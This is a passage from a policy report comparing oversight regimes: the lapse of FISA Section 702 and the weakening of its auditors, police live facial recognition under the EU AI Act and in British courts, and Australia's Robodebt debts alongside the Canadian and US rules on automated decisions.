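Congress could not agree on another renewal in 2026. Republican opponents helped defeat extensions of five years and 18 months in April, according to Michigan Public (2026). The House then passed a three-year renewal, which Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, criticised for lacking a warrant requirement. The Senate declined to take it up, The Washington Times (2026) reported, and Congress passed two short extensions instead. Some campaigners preferred no law to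 an unreformed one, including Guariglia (2026), who called for a warrant requirement "or bust" in *The 702 Ultimatum*.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but surveillance continued because the surveillance court had approved another year of collection in March, and that approval remains valid. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. In November, intelligence officials asked Congress to restore the law, and some members hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. More than 25 civil society groups opposed this and asked for a warrant rule. The matter was still unsettled on 18 November.

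The lapse gives supporters of a warrant rule less leverage than they might have expected, because the agencies can carry on for months without a new law.

### The removal of overseers

Most of the auditors work for the executive branch, which can weaken them without going through Congress. Two such bodies lost ground in 2025.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board studies whether counterterrorism programmes respect people's rights, but it does not audit individual searches. Congress adopted several recommendations from its 2023 report on Section 702. Early in 2025 President Trump removed two Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten. The chair also left, leaving one member, a Republican. The Record reported that the board could no longer open or close projects, though its staff could continue work it had already approved. LeBlanc and Felten sued, alleging that the only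 purpose of the removals was to leave the board without a quorum, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

A federal judge overturned the removals in May 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended that ruling on 1 July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). In October it put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided whether the president could fire members of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). Before Section 702 came up for renewal in April 2026, the PCLOB published a new report on it in the name of its staff instead of its members.

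The second body was the FBI's Office of Internal Auditing. In May 2025 the *New York Times* reported that FBI Director Kash Patel had closed it, according to The Independent's *FBI closes unit that watched for misuse of national security surveillance*. The office is more accurately described as demoted. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General later said that the FBI had abolished the post of the office's head, who resigned in April, and moved the auditors into its Inspection Division under a more junior manager. In October 2025 the reorganisation still needed the Justice Department's approval. Staff said their work had not changed, and an undated ODNI fact sheet states that the office reviews every search for an American.

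The office was understaffed even before this. Its national security unit had three employees, three contractors and more than a dozen vacancies, which a government hiring freeze in January 2025 had stopped it from filling. The contract that supplied half of its auditors was due to end in 2026.

That makes the Justice Department's lawyers more important, but their legal duty to audit every search for an American was due to end on 20 April 2026. The inspector general recommended that they keep auditing after that date, because the FBI's own auditors had neither the people nor the expertise to take over. The surveillance court's judges are much harder for a president to remove, but they learn about improper searches mainly from those same lawyers.

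## Police facial recognition: prior approval in the EU, later challenge in Britain

A live facial recognition camera checks everyone who walks past it, almost none of whom the police are looking for, whereas FBI staff choose whose messages to search for. EU law bans the police from using these cameras unless a court or independent authority approves. British police forces approve their own deployments, and a judge reviews them only if somebody sues.

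### From watchlist to police stop

The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, has used live facial recognition since 2016. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) describes how the system works. Before a deployment, officers compile a watchlist of photographs, and software converts each face into a set of numbers. Cameras then film people in the street, and the software converts their faces the same way and scores how closely each resembles those on the watchlist.

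If a score passes a threshold the police have set, the system produces an alert. Trained officers then compare the two pictures and decide whether to approach the person. Under Met policy, an alert alone does not justify an arrest, search or detention. If there is no match, the system deletes the person's numbers at once and blurs their face on the officers' screen.

Longer watchlists produce more false alerts because each passer-by has more chances to resemble somebody on the list. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the Met's system in 2023 at a threshold of 0.6. It found one false alert for every 60,000 faces with 1,000 names on the watchlist, and one for every 6,000 faces with 10,000 names. The Met's lists averaged about 15,500 names between September 2024 and May 2025.

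The Met has recorded fewer false alerts on the street than these tests would suggest. From January to early September 2024 it had one for every 33,435 faces scanned. It used a threshold of 0.6 for most of that time, then raised it in two steps to 0.64 in July. In the year to September 2025 the system produced ten false alerts, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group that opposes the technology, counted more than 3 million people scanned in that year. The table applies each rate to two crowds.

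| Conditions | False alerts per face | Crowd of 60,000 | Crowd of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, threshold 0.6, 1,000 names | 1 in 60,000 | 1 | 17 |
| Test, threshold 0.6, 10,000 names | 1 in 6,000 | 10 | 167 |
| Street, January to September 2024, threshold mostly 0.6 | 1 in 33,435 | 2 | 30 |
| Street, year to September 2025, threshold 0.64 | About 1 in 300,000 | 0.2 | 3 |

The higher threshold probably explains part of the improvement, though the places and watchlists changed too. Raising the threshold also makes the system miss more of the people the police are looking for.

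The share of alerts that are false also depends on where the police put the camera. In the 2024 period, the system produced about one alert for every 700 faces, and 2.1% of alerts were false. At those rates, a crowd of 60,000 would produce about 85 alerts, two of them false. If the police used the same software on a crowd of the same size in a place with a tenth as many wanted people, they would get about eight correct alerts and still about two false ones, so nearly one alert in five would point to the wrong person.

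### How approval works under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, formally *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, prohibits the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions. The ban has applied since February 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes three narrow exceptions, which each member state may choose to use. They cover:

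- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes, such as murder or rape, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A state that wants to use any of these exceptions must pass its own detailed rules and send them to the European Commission within 30 days. It can also be stricter than the Act.

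Suppose a child has been kidnapped and the police in a country with such rules want to put facial recognition cameras in a railway station. They must first assess how this would affect people's fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. They then send a request explaining their reasons to a judge or an independent authority whose decision is binding. The judge or authority needs objective evidence or clear indications that the cameras are necessary and proportionate, and must limit when and where the police may use them and whom they may look for. *Recital 35*, part of the Act's explanatory text, says that each use needs an "express and specific" authorisation.

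The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are targeting. They may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on the software's output alone. They must notify the national AI regulator and the national data protection regulator of each use. Both regulators report to the Commission every year, and their reports include the number of requests that approvers decided and the results. The Commission also publishes its own annual report.

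The Act's *Article 5 Prohibited AI practices* lets the police start using facial recognition without approval in an emergency, but they must request approval within 24 hours. If the approver refuses, the police must end the deployment immediately and delete the data and results, though deletion could not undo a wrongful stop. The 24-hour deadline is shorter than the three working days that British law allows for reviewing an urgent hacking warrant, but a facial recognition deployment may last only a few hours. At one busy London shopping centre, the Met's cameras scanned about 97 faces a minute. At that rate, four hours of urgent use would scan more than 23,000 faces, and the police could pack up the cameras before anyone independent saw the request.

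The Act is more permissive about recorded footage. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that the general ban covers live identification, not later searches of material such as CCTV recordings. Under Article 26, police must request approval to search recordings for a particular suspect, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They need no approval for a first attempt to identify a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the crime, such as a shop camera's picture of a robber. The Act forbids untargeted searches that have no link to a crime. Article 26 is one of the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which the Act scheduled to take effect later than the ban.

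Live cameras let officers stop someone on the spot, which may justify the stricter rule. But searches of recordings can intrude on privacy just as much, since they could show where a person has been over several weeks.

### Bridges: the first British challenge

No British statute deals specifically with police facial recognition. Forces rely on their general common law duty to prevent and detect crime, together with data protection law, equality law and their own published policies. An officer must approve each deployment in writing, but that officer works for the force that wants it. Courts can later decide whether the policy or a particular use was lawful.

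The first successful challenge, according to Tomlinson (2020), in *R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales*, came from a Cardiff man, Edward Bridges. He lost in the High Court in 2019. The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) then found three breaches of the law:

- The force's policies did not say clearly enough who could go on a watchlist or where officers could use the cameras. One category covered anyone about whom the police wanted intelligence.
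- The force had not properly assessed the risks to people's data.
- It had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as its equality duty required.

The force had to set out who could go on a watchlist and where cameras could go, and to correct its data assessment and its checks for bias. The judges did not ban the technology or write a new policy for the force, but they did say that police policies should require the immediate deletion of data about people who do not match anyone on the list, which the force was already doing.

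Bridges lost his claim that the use of the cameras was disproportionate. The court considered the effect negligible for someone who was neither on the watchlist nor stopped, and did not think the number of people affected gave it more weight. That reasoning makes it very hard for a passer-by to challenge the scale of a deployment, because each person's claim is small however many people the cameras scan.

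### The challenge to the Metropolitan Police

In February 2024, near London Bridge station, the Met's cameras matched Shaun Thompson to a photograph of his brother, who was wanted by a court. Thompson is a Black community worker who volunteers with a group that tries to keep young people out of crime. Holgate and Farbey record that the officers doubted the match but still questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. He proved his identity with a picture of his passport. Big Brother Watch's *Met Police face major legal challenge over use of live facial recognition* says the police held him for almost 30 minutes.

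Thompson sued in May 2024 with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. The Met had already decided in March to review its policy, so the lawsuit was not the only reason for the changes that followed. In June the Met accepted that parts of the policy were unclear and might seem more permissive than intended. It published a new policy in September, and in December the two sides agreed a settlement that included a payment to Thompson.

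The new policy allows live facial recognition for policing "hotspots", protecting important sites and public events, and finding someone whom specific intelligence places in an area. A hotspot is an area a few hundred metres across that ranks in the top quarter of its police district for crime, or for how fast crime is rising. The officer who approves a deployment must consider whether a less intrusive method would work and whether the benefits justify the intrusion. A commander on the ground can stop the operation at any time.

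Thompson and Carlo then challenged the new policy, arguing that it left officers too free to choose where to put the cameras. Their expert estimated that the hotspot rules would allow cameras in 85% of London, and later revised this to 62% by counting only roads. The Met calculated that it could physically use the cameras in hotspots covering only 7.6% of the city. The judges refused to admit the expert's reports. They thought the proportion of London covered did not show whether the rules prevented arbitrary decisions.

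On 21 April 2026 the High Court dismissed the claim. The judges found that the policy's limits on purpose, people and place worked together, and that the duty to consider proportionality was a real constraint. The claimants had chosen not to argue that the Met's use of the technology was disproportionate, and the judges said they were not deciding whether it was a good way to police London. Page (2026) notes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. The claimants have asked supporters to help pay for an appeal, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight*.

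### How much the Met uses it

The Metropolitan Police carried out 130 deployments between 11 September 2024 and 10 May 2025, scanning about 1.7 million faces. Its annual total of 962 arrests comes from its own *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The table's Westminster figures come from Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*, and those for Croydon, in south London, come from SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

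| Place and period | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, year to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 962 | About 3,100 |
| Westminster, 2025 (34 deployments) | Over 1 million | 147 | About 6,800 |
| Croydon, fixed cameras, October 2025 to March 2026 | Over 470,000 | 173 | About 2,700 |

The Met says more than a quarter of the 962 people arrested were involved in violence against women and girls. It also reported that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% from the previous year. Without a comparison with similar areas, it is unclear how much the cameras contributed to that fall.

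Arrest figures also leave out people whom the police correctly matched and stopped but had no reason to arrest. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, officers used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their restrictions, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The police see such stops as a way of managing dangerous people, but the stops also interrupted a day out for the 79 who were not arrested.

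### What each system would catch

Under the EU's rules, an approver should catch an unjustified deployment before the cameras scan anyone. An approver would probably refuse most of the Met's hotspot operations, since a typical one looks for thousands of people at once and the offences can include ordinary theft. But this is mainly because the AI Act permits so few purposes, and a judge applying the Met's broader policy might approve most of the same deployments. In Britain, a court may never consider whether a deployment was justified, and in the 2026 case it did not.

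A badly built watchlist should also be easier to catch in advance. In 2023 and 2024, the Met's records showed some watchlists of the same size for different places. Holgate and Farbey agreed that coincidence could not easily explain this and that the police might have used the same list twice, but they could not decide the point because the claimants had not made it part of their case. An approver could have asked why a list made for one neighbourhood was suitable for another. An inspector with access to the lists could have asked the same question afterwards and checked whether each person belonged on them.

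Bias in the software or its threshold is harder to see from a single request. The National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant differences in accuracy by race or gender. Yet eight of the ten people the Met's system falsely flagged in the year to September 2025 were black. Even if 40% of the people scanned had been black, chance alone would make black people eight or more of the ten only about 1% of the time.

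This does not prove that the algorithm is biased. The cameras may have been in areas with more black residents, or the watchlists may have contained more black people for passers-by to resemble. To test these explanations, an auditor would need to know the ethnic make-up of both the crowds and the watchlists. The 2026 case did not clarify this, because the claimants' lawyers barely argued the point. *Bridges*, however, established that police forces themselves have a legal duty to look for bias.

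Prior approval would probably not have prevented the wrongful stop of Thompson. A court wanted his brother, so the brother belonged on the list, and the software correctly detected a close resemblance. Officers then wrongly kept pressing Thompson even though they doubted the match. A later claim was the right check for this. Thompson knew what had happened to him, unlike most targets of secret surveillance, and the claim brought him compensation within ten months.

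His case shows the limit of approving deployments. The Met's operations in 2024 and 2025 scanned an average of about 13,000 faces each, so one approval would cover thousands of comparisons and perhaps a dozen or more alerts. No judge could review each alert before the person walked past. The AI Act partly addresses this by restricting the police to specific targets and requiring more than a match before they take legal action against someone. But an officer still has to decide in seconds whether to stop a person, and only training or a later check can improve that decision.

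### Would approval be too slow?

The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, argues that policing will fail if it cannot "keep pace with criminals through technology", as quoted in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). Speed matters when the police learn that a dangerous suspect is in a particular street and may soon leave. An emergency procedure like the EU's would cover such cases.

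The argument is much weaker for hotspot deployments. The Met plans them through a central committee and normally announces them in advance on its website, so an independent approver would have time to read the application. The 130 deployments in eight months averaged about four a week, while Britain's Judicial Commissioners already consider about 140 surveillance applications a week.

Permanent cameras make the approver's job harder because a camera on a lamppost, unlike a van that leaves at the end of the day, could run for months on one approval while the watchlist changes. Each approval would need to expire, and somebody would need to check the results before renewing it. The Met had already installed some permanent cameras in Croydon, but in their 2026 ruling Holgate and Farbey declined to consider what such cameras might lead to, because they thought it would be speculation.

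### The government's proposed law

Between December 2025 and February 2026, the British government consulted the public on new legislation. According to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use*, one question was whether some uses should need approval from a senior officer or an independent body.

On 4 November 2026 the Home Office announced plans for a new independent watchdog that would monitor whether police forces follow the rules and, in extreme cases, could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. Police would also have to use independently tested tools and follow a legally binding code of practice. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) adds that the watchdog would take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies.

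The law would also allow facial recognition only when officers believe that wanted people could be in the area. Bridges's lawyer had asked for a similar but stricter condition, which the courts did not consider necessary. Parliament can impose a limit because it thinks the limit wise, without having to find the existing rules unlawful as a judge must. But the proposed wording is weak, since wanted people "could" be in almost any busy part of London.

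The Home Office's announcement describes stronger after-the-fact control but does not mention independent approval for each deployment. The watchdog could review many deployments together without waiting for a victim to sue. That would help it find reused watchlists or patterns of false alerts, if it gets the data and staff.

William Webster, the commissioner who currently oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plans but wanted to know what the tests of necessity and proportionality would be and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. He also said in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) that he had seen police forces use live facial recognition in different ways, which a national code could help to correct.

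Meanwhile, the government is spending £11 million to triple the number of facial recognition vans in England and Wales. Critics say the police are "rushing ahead" without regulation, according to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026). Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reports that the Met plans to start using permanent cameras on Oxford Street, one of London's busiest shopping streets, in December 2026. When Webster commented on 17 November, the government had not put its bill before Parliament.

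## Australia's automated welfare debts and the approval of systems before use

Shaun Thompson's claim against the Metropolitan Police put right one wrongful stop. In Australia, people won hundreds of cases after an automated system wrongly recorded them as owing the government money, but the government kept using the system. The tribunal members who heard those cases had identified the fault the debts shared, but they could cancel only the debt in each case.

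The system, which became known as Robodebt, used simple arithmetic and no machine learning, but it applied one bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people, as an AI system could. It is unusually well documented because a royal commission (a public inquiry that can compel evidence) examined it in 2022 and 2023. The history that follows draws mainly on the overview by the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

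### How averaging created a debt

People on Australian benefits reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services, which paid them less for any fortnight in which they earned more than a set amount. The aim was to help people when they had little or no work.

Robodebt checked those reports against the tax office's records, which came from employers and often gave only a total for the year. The software divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had stated. If the result did not match what the person had reported, the department asked for an explanation. Anyone who did not reply, or could not disprove the average, could end up with a debt. People who confirmed that the yearly total was correct could also end up with one, because nobody warned them that the department would then average it.

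Suppose Mia has no work from July to December and claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight. (Sums are in Australian dollars, and the benefit rules are simplified.) The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight. In January she stops claiming and starts a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight. By the end of June, when the Australian tax year ends, she has earned $26,000, an average of $1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights.

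| Mia's 13 fortnights on benefit | What happened | What Robodebt assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Correct benefit per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Correct benefit in total | $6,500 | $650 |
| Benefit she received | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,850 |

Mia reported her earnings honestly and received the right benefit, but the department would demand $5,850 from her and could add a 10% penalty. If her employer had stated that she worked only from January to June, the software would have averaged her pay over those months and found no debt. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the tax year.

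Students were especially exposed. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that Australia's academic and tax years do not coincide, so a student's earnings can differ greatly between the two halves of a tax year.

The department had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. Each year, staff picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacted the person and, if necessary, got details from the employer before claiming a debt. From September 2016, Robodebt sent 20,000 notices a week. People had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, though the department had told them on its website to keep payslips for only six months.

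### Refunds and two settlements

Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, sometimes by taking it from their benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

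In 2020 the government announced that it would refund the money and cancel the remaining debts. Victims had also started a class action, which the government settled that November, on the day the trial was due to begin. The settlement of about $112 million covered interest on the money taken and the lawyers' costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

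The royal commission then published thousands of documents that the victims' lawyers had not seen. Two members of the class applied to reopen the settlement, arguing that the documents showed officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more: $475 million for compensation, up to $60 million for distributing it, and up to $13.5 million for legal costs.

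The court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered for it and that the scheme's total cost to the government is more than $2.4 billion. People who repaid a debt based wholly on averaging can take a fixed $1,750 or ask for an individual assessment. The last assessed payments should arrive by July 2028, thirteen years after Robodebt began. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death.

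### The warning that disappeared before Cabinet approval

The first check on Robodebt identified a possible legal problem. The Department of Human Services devised the scheme, but the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare law. Social Services asked its lawyers about the idea and received their answer in November 2014, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. The lawyers said the law required the department to consider what people actually earned in each fortnight, so averaging income might not be consistent with it. A policy adviser added that debts calculated this way might be wrong.

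In February 2015, officials told ministers that the scheme would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, agreed that the departments should work on that change. By 3 March, the departments had drafted a Cabinet proposal stating that no new legislation was necessary. The draft did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way of assessing income would stay the same. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

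Holmes did not find it credible that anyone closely involved believed the plan had changed so much in a few weeks, since the expected savings had barely changed. She also noted that Parliament and the public would have resisted a new law, because it would have needed to change people's entitlements retrospectively. She found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask why the legal warning had disappeared.

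The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal. It cleared Morrison and three officials of corrupt conduct.

Cabinet is part of the government, so its approval was not prior authorization by an independent body. But it failed as one would expect independent authorization to fail when the applicant leaves out an important fact. The lawyers had found the fault before the launch without examining any debts, but nothing required the government to resolve their objection before going ahead.

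### Hundreds of rulings that changed one debt each

People who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could set aside the department's decision and make a new one. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of his rulings against Robodebt. The reasoning in such rulings was that an average of someone's income does not show what they earned in a particular fortnight, so by itself it cannot prove that they owe anything.

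Other members reached the same conclusion. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the royal commission counted 431 decisions against averaging and 114 that accepted it, so the government lost on this point about four times out of five.

The department did what the tribunal ordered in each case but kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal any of Carney's rulings. If it thought they were wrong, it could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, and a further appeal could have led to a court ruling. Its agreement with Social Services said that rulings with a significant legal error should be referred for a possible appeal.

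The tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions, so the rulings were also easy to ignore. People with the same kind of debt could not look up earlier cases to support their own. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran the department's internal reviews told the royal commission she had never read an important 2017 ruling against the scheme.

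The department also faced little financial pressure to stop. The 431 decisions amount to about one for every thousand people with a Robodebt. Most people never reached the tribunal, partly because the debt notices did not explain the calculation. As long as most people paid or gave up, the department could lose nearly every appeal and still collect a lot of money.

The tribunal members recognised the common cause of the complaints and explained it in their rulings, which partly contradicts the prediction that a body hearing complaints one at a time would miss it. But they had no power to order the department to stop using the method, and no one in the department had the job of reading the rulings together. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) records Holmes's finding that neither department had a system for doing so.

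One 2018 tribunal ruling, which relied on an article Carney had written about the law, did lead Social Services to ask a private law firm, Clayton Utz, for advice. In August the firm sent draft advice that the law did not allow this kind of averaging. Social Services never asked for a final version and did not act on the draft.

### The Ombudsman's review

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints about the federal government and can also start an investigation without a complaint. In January 2017, after newspapers had published many stories about false debts, the acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, was examining Robodebt. Unlike the tribunal, he could look at the system as a whole, and he intended to consider whether it was lawful.

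Social Services obtained new advice from one of its lawyers saying that the department could use averages "as a last resort" if a person had not provided better information. The advice cited no statute or court case to support this. Social Services gave this advice to the Ombudsman but withheld the 2014 advice.

When the Ombudsman pressed for any earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 document and falsely said that Human Services had since changed the plan to let people correct the tax office's figures. The plan had included this from the start. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It referred neither Wilson nor Withnell for prosecution because there was not enough admissible evidence.

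The Ombudsman's draft report raised questions about the scheme's legality, but the final version of April 2017 left them out. It described many technical problems but concluded that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. Glenn later told the royal commission that he still had doubts at the time and should have referred the matter to a tribunal, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023).

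Ministers then used the report to defend Robodebt against journalists, welfare groups and a critical Senate committee. Holmes concluded that the investigation "did more harm than good", as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. The Ombudsman's office raised the legal question again in 2018, but Human Services persuaded it to leave the issue out of its next report too.

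MI5's false assurances had a similar effect on its overseers, but deception only partly explains the Ombudsman's report. By the end, the Ombudsman had the 2014 advice, an unconvincing account of why it no longer applied, and enough doubt to draft a passage about it. Publishing that passage, even without an answer, would have been much better than issuing a report that appeared to clear the scheme.

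### The court cases that ended the scheme

In 2019 two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court, which could give a public ruling on whether averaging was lawful. In the first case, Masterton, government lawyers advised in March that averaging could not prove the debt. Human Services recalculated the debt from the claimant's actual income and got zero. According to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022), internal emails showed that the department chose to recalculate the debt instead of letting the test case proceed.

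The government lawyers had also suggested asking the Solicitor-General, who gives the government its most authoritative legal advice. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady. The government settled the second case, Amato, and in November agreed to a court declaration that the averaged data could not prove the debt. On 19 November it announced that it would stop raising debts based only on averages.

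That was five years after the first legal warning. A complaint did end Robodebt, but only because it reached a court and the government could not limit the court's decision to one person. Even in court, the government avoided a ruling in the first case by dropping the debt.

### What approval beforehand would have needed

An independent approver in 2015 could have caught the fault, but only if they knew how the software calculated a debt and saw the legal advice about that method. A description like the one Cabinet received would not have been enough. Because Human Services wanted the scheme to go ahead, the approver would also have needed the power to demand documents and to refuse permission until someone answered the lawyers' objection.

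The department could have tested Robodebt on old files in which staff had already obtained payslips, by averaging those people's yearly income and counting how many false debts this produced. Even a modest sample would probably have revealed the problem. Ordinary software testing would not have helped much, because although Robodebt had plenty of bugs, such as counting the same earnings twice when an employer's name did not match, the averaging worked as its designers intended.

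The department had another warning from its 2015 pilots, in which only about 40% of people made contact, so most people would probably get an averaged debt by default. It launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots. By late January 2017, 76% of the people the system had processed had debts based on averaging. An approval that covered only the pilots would have required someone to look at their results before the expansion.

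An approver could still have wrongly approved the system. About a fifth of the tribunal decisions accepted averaging, though some of those may have involved people with steady incomes. A mistaken approval would have given ministers the same protection that the Ombudsman's report did. That risk is a good argument for publishing the approver's reasons and letting people challenge them in court.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a narrower measure, that every new budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law and that any legal advice on that question go to Cabinet with it. The proposal would also have to state whether the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's own legal service, has reviewed the advice and agrees with it. These requirements would have shown Cabinet the 2014 warning with little extra work, though ministers could still have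 ignored it.

### Canada's directive

Canada has a more general rule, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It applies to systems that make, or help officials make, administrative decisions about people. Unlike many AI rules, it covers software that follows fixed rules, so it would have covered a system like Robodebt. It does not automatically apply to old systems. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, departments must check compliance when they significantly modify a system developed or bought after 1 April 2020.

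Before a Canadian government department puts a system into use, it fills in an online questionnaire about the system's design, its data and the decisions it will affect. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the answers produce a percentage score, which places the system at one of four levels, from level 1 (little impact) to level 4 (very high impact). The department must publish the results and update the assessment on a schedule, or when it changes what the system does.

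Higher levels bring stricter duties:

- From level 2 upwards, the department must get a peer review of the system.
- The level affects how much the department must tell people about its use of automation.
- At levels 3 and 4, a person must make the final decision.
- A level 3 system needs approval from the head of the department, and a level 4 system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

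Robodebt would almost certainly have reached level 2, so somebody outside the project would have reviewed it. But the reviewer might have been a software expert with no reason to ask whether averaging complied with welfare law. The department also chooses its own reviewers, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

Requiring a person to make the final decision would probably not have caught the fault. In 2015 Human Services ran a manual version of Robodebt, in which staff used the same tax data to raise debts against people who did not respond. An official who thinks averaging is lawful will work more slowly than the software but make the same mistake.

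Ministerial approval might not have helped either, since a committee of ministers approved Robodebt. Publication is the more promising part of the directive. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the government about the faults of averaging in December 2016, three months after the full launch. If Human Services had published an honest description of the method, the council could have objected before the notices went out.

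### The American memo

The United States has similar rules for federal agencies. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces them to a decade of work by campaigners, companies and academics. The Biden administration issued the first version in 2024. In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced it with Office of Management and Budget memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which kept the idea of minimum safeguards.

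The safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Under the memo, AI is presumed to be high-impact if an agency uses it to decide who keeps a benefit, detect benefit fraud or impose penalties on claimants. Intelligence agencies do not have to follow the safeguards, and the memo does not cover AI in national security systems.

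Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it under realistic conditions. It must also write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on the public. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official then signs to accept the risk. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it for changes, train the staff who use it, and give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate.

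Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following these practices, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a safeguard that would increase the overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must review each waiver every year, and the agency must report it to the budget office and publish a summary.

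The chief AI officer decides on waivers and is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, so the officer has a reason to grant them. The annual review and the published summary offer some protection if somebody outside the agency reads them.

A more basic weakness of M-25-21 is that its definition of AI excludes software "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". Robodebt's calculation, which divided a yearly income by 26 and compared the result with a fortnightly report, follows such rules. An American agency could therefore automate the same calculation without following any of the memo's safeguards, though it would still have to obey other laws. A rule about automated decisions should depend on how the decision affects people, as Canada's does, because a simple formula can do as much harm as a complicated model.

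### Do these rules amount to independent approval?

A fair objection to both rules is that they rely mostly on agencies assessing themselves. In the American system, the reviewer works for the agency and can only comment. The agency can choose who accepts the risk, and the budget office encourages it to pick an official responsible for the programme's results. Canada allows reviewers from outside the department, but they cannot block a system. Both rules provide much weaker independent control than the French system for automated terrorism searches, in which an independent commission can block the measure.

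Robodebt supports the objection. The Social Services lawyers worked for a different department from the one that devised the scheme, so they were more independent than the reviewer that M-25-21 requires. Their advice was correct, but the scheme went ahead. Two years later another lawyer in the same department wrote advice supporting averaging, and the royal commission found that pressure had influenced it.

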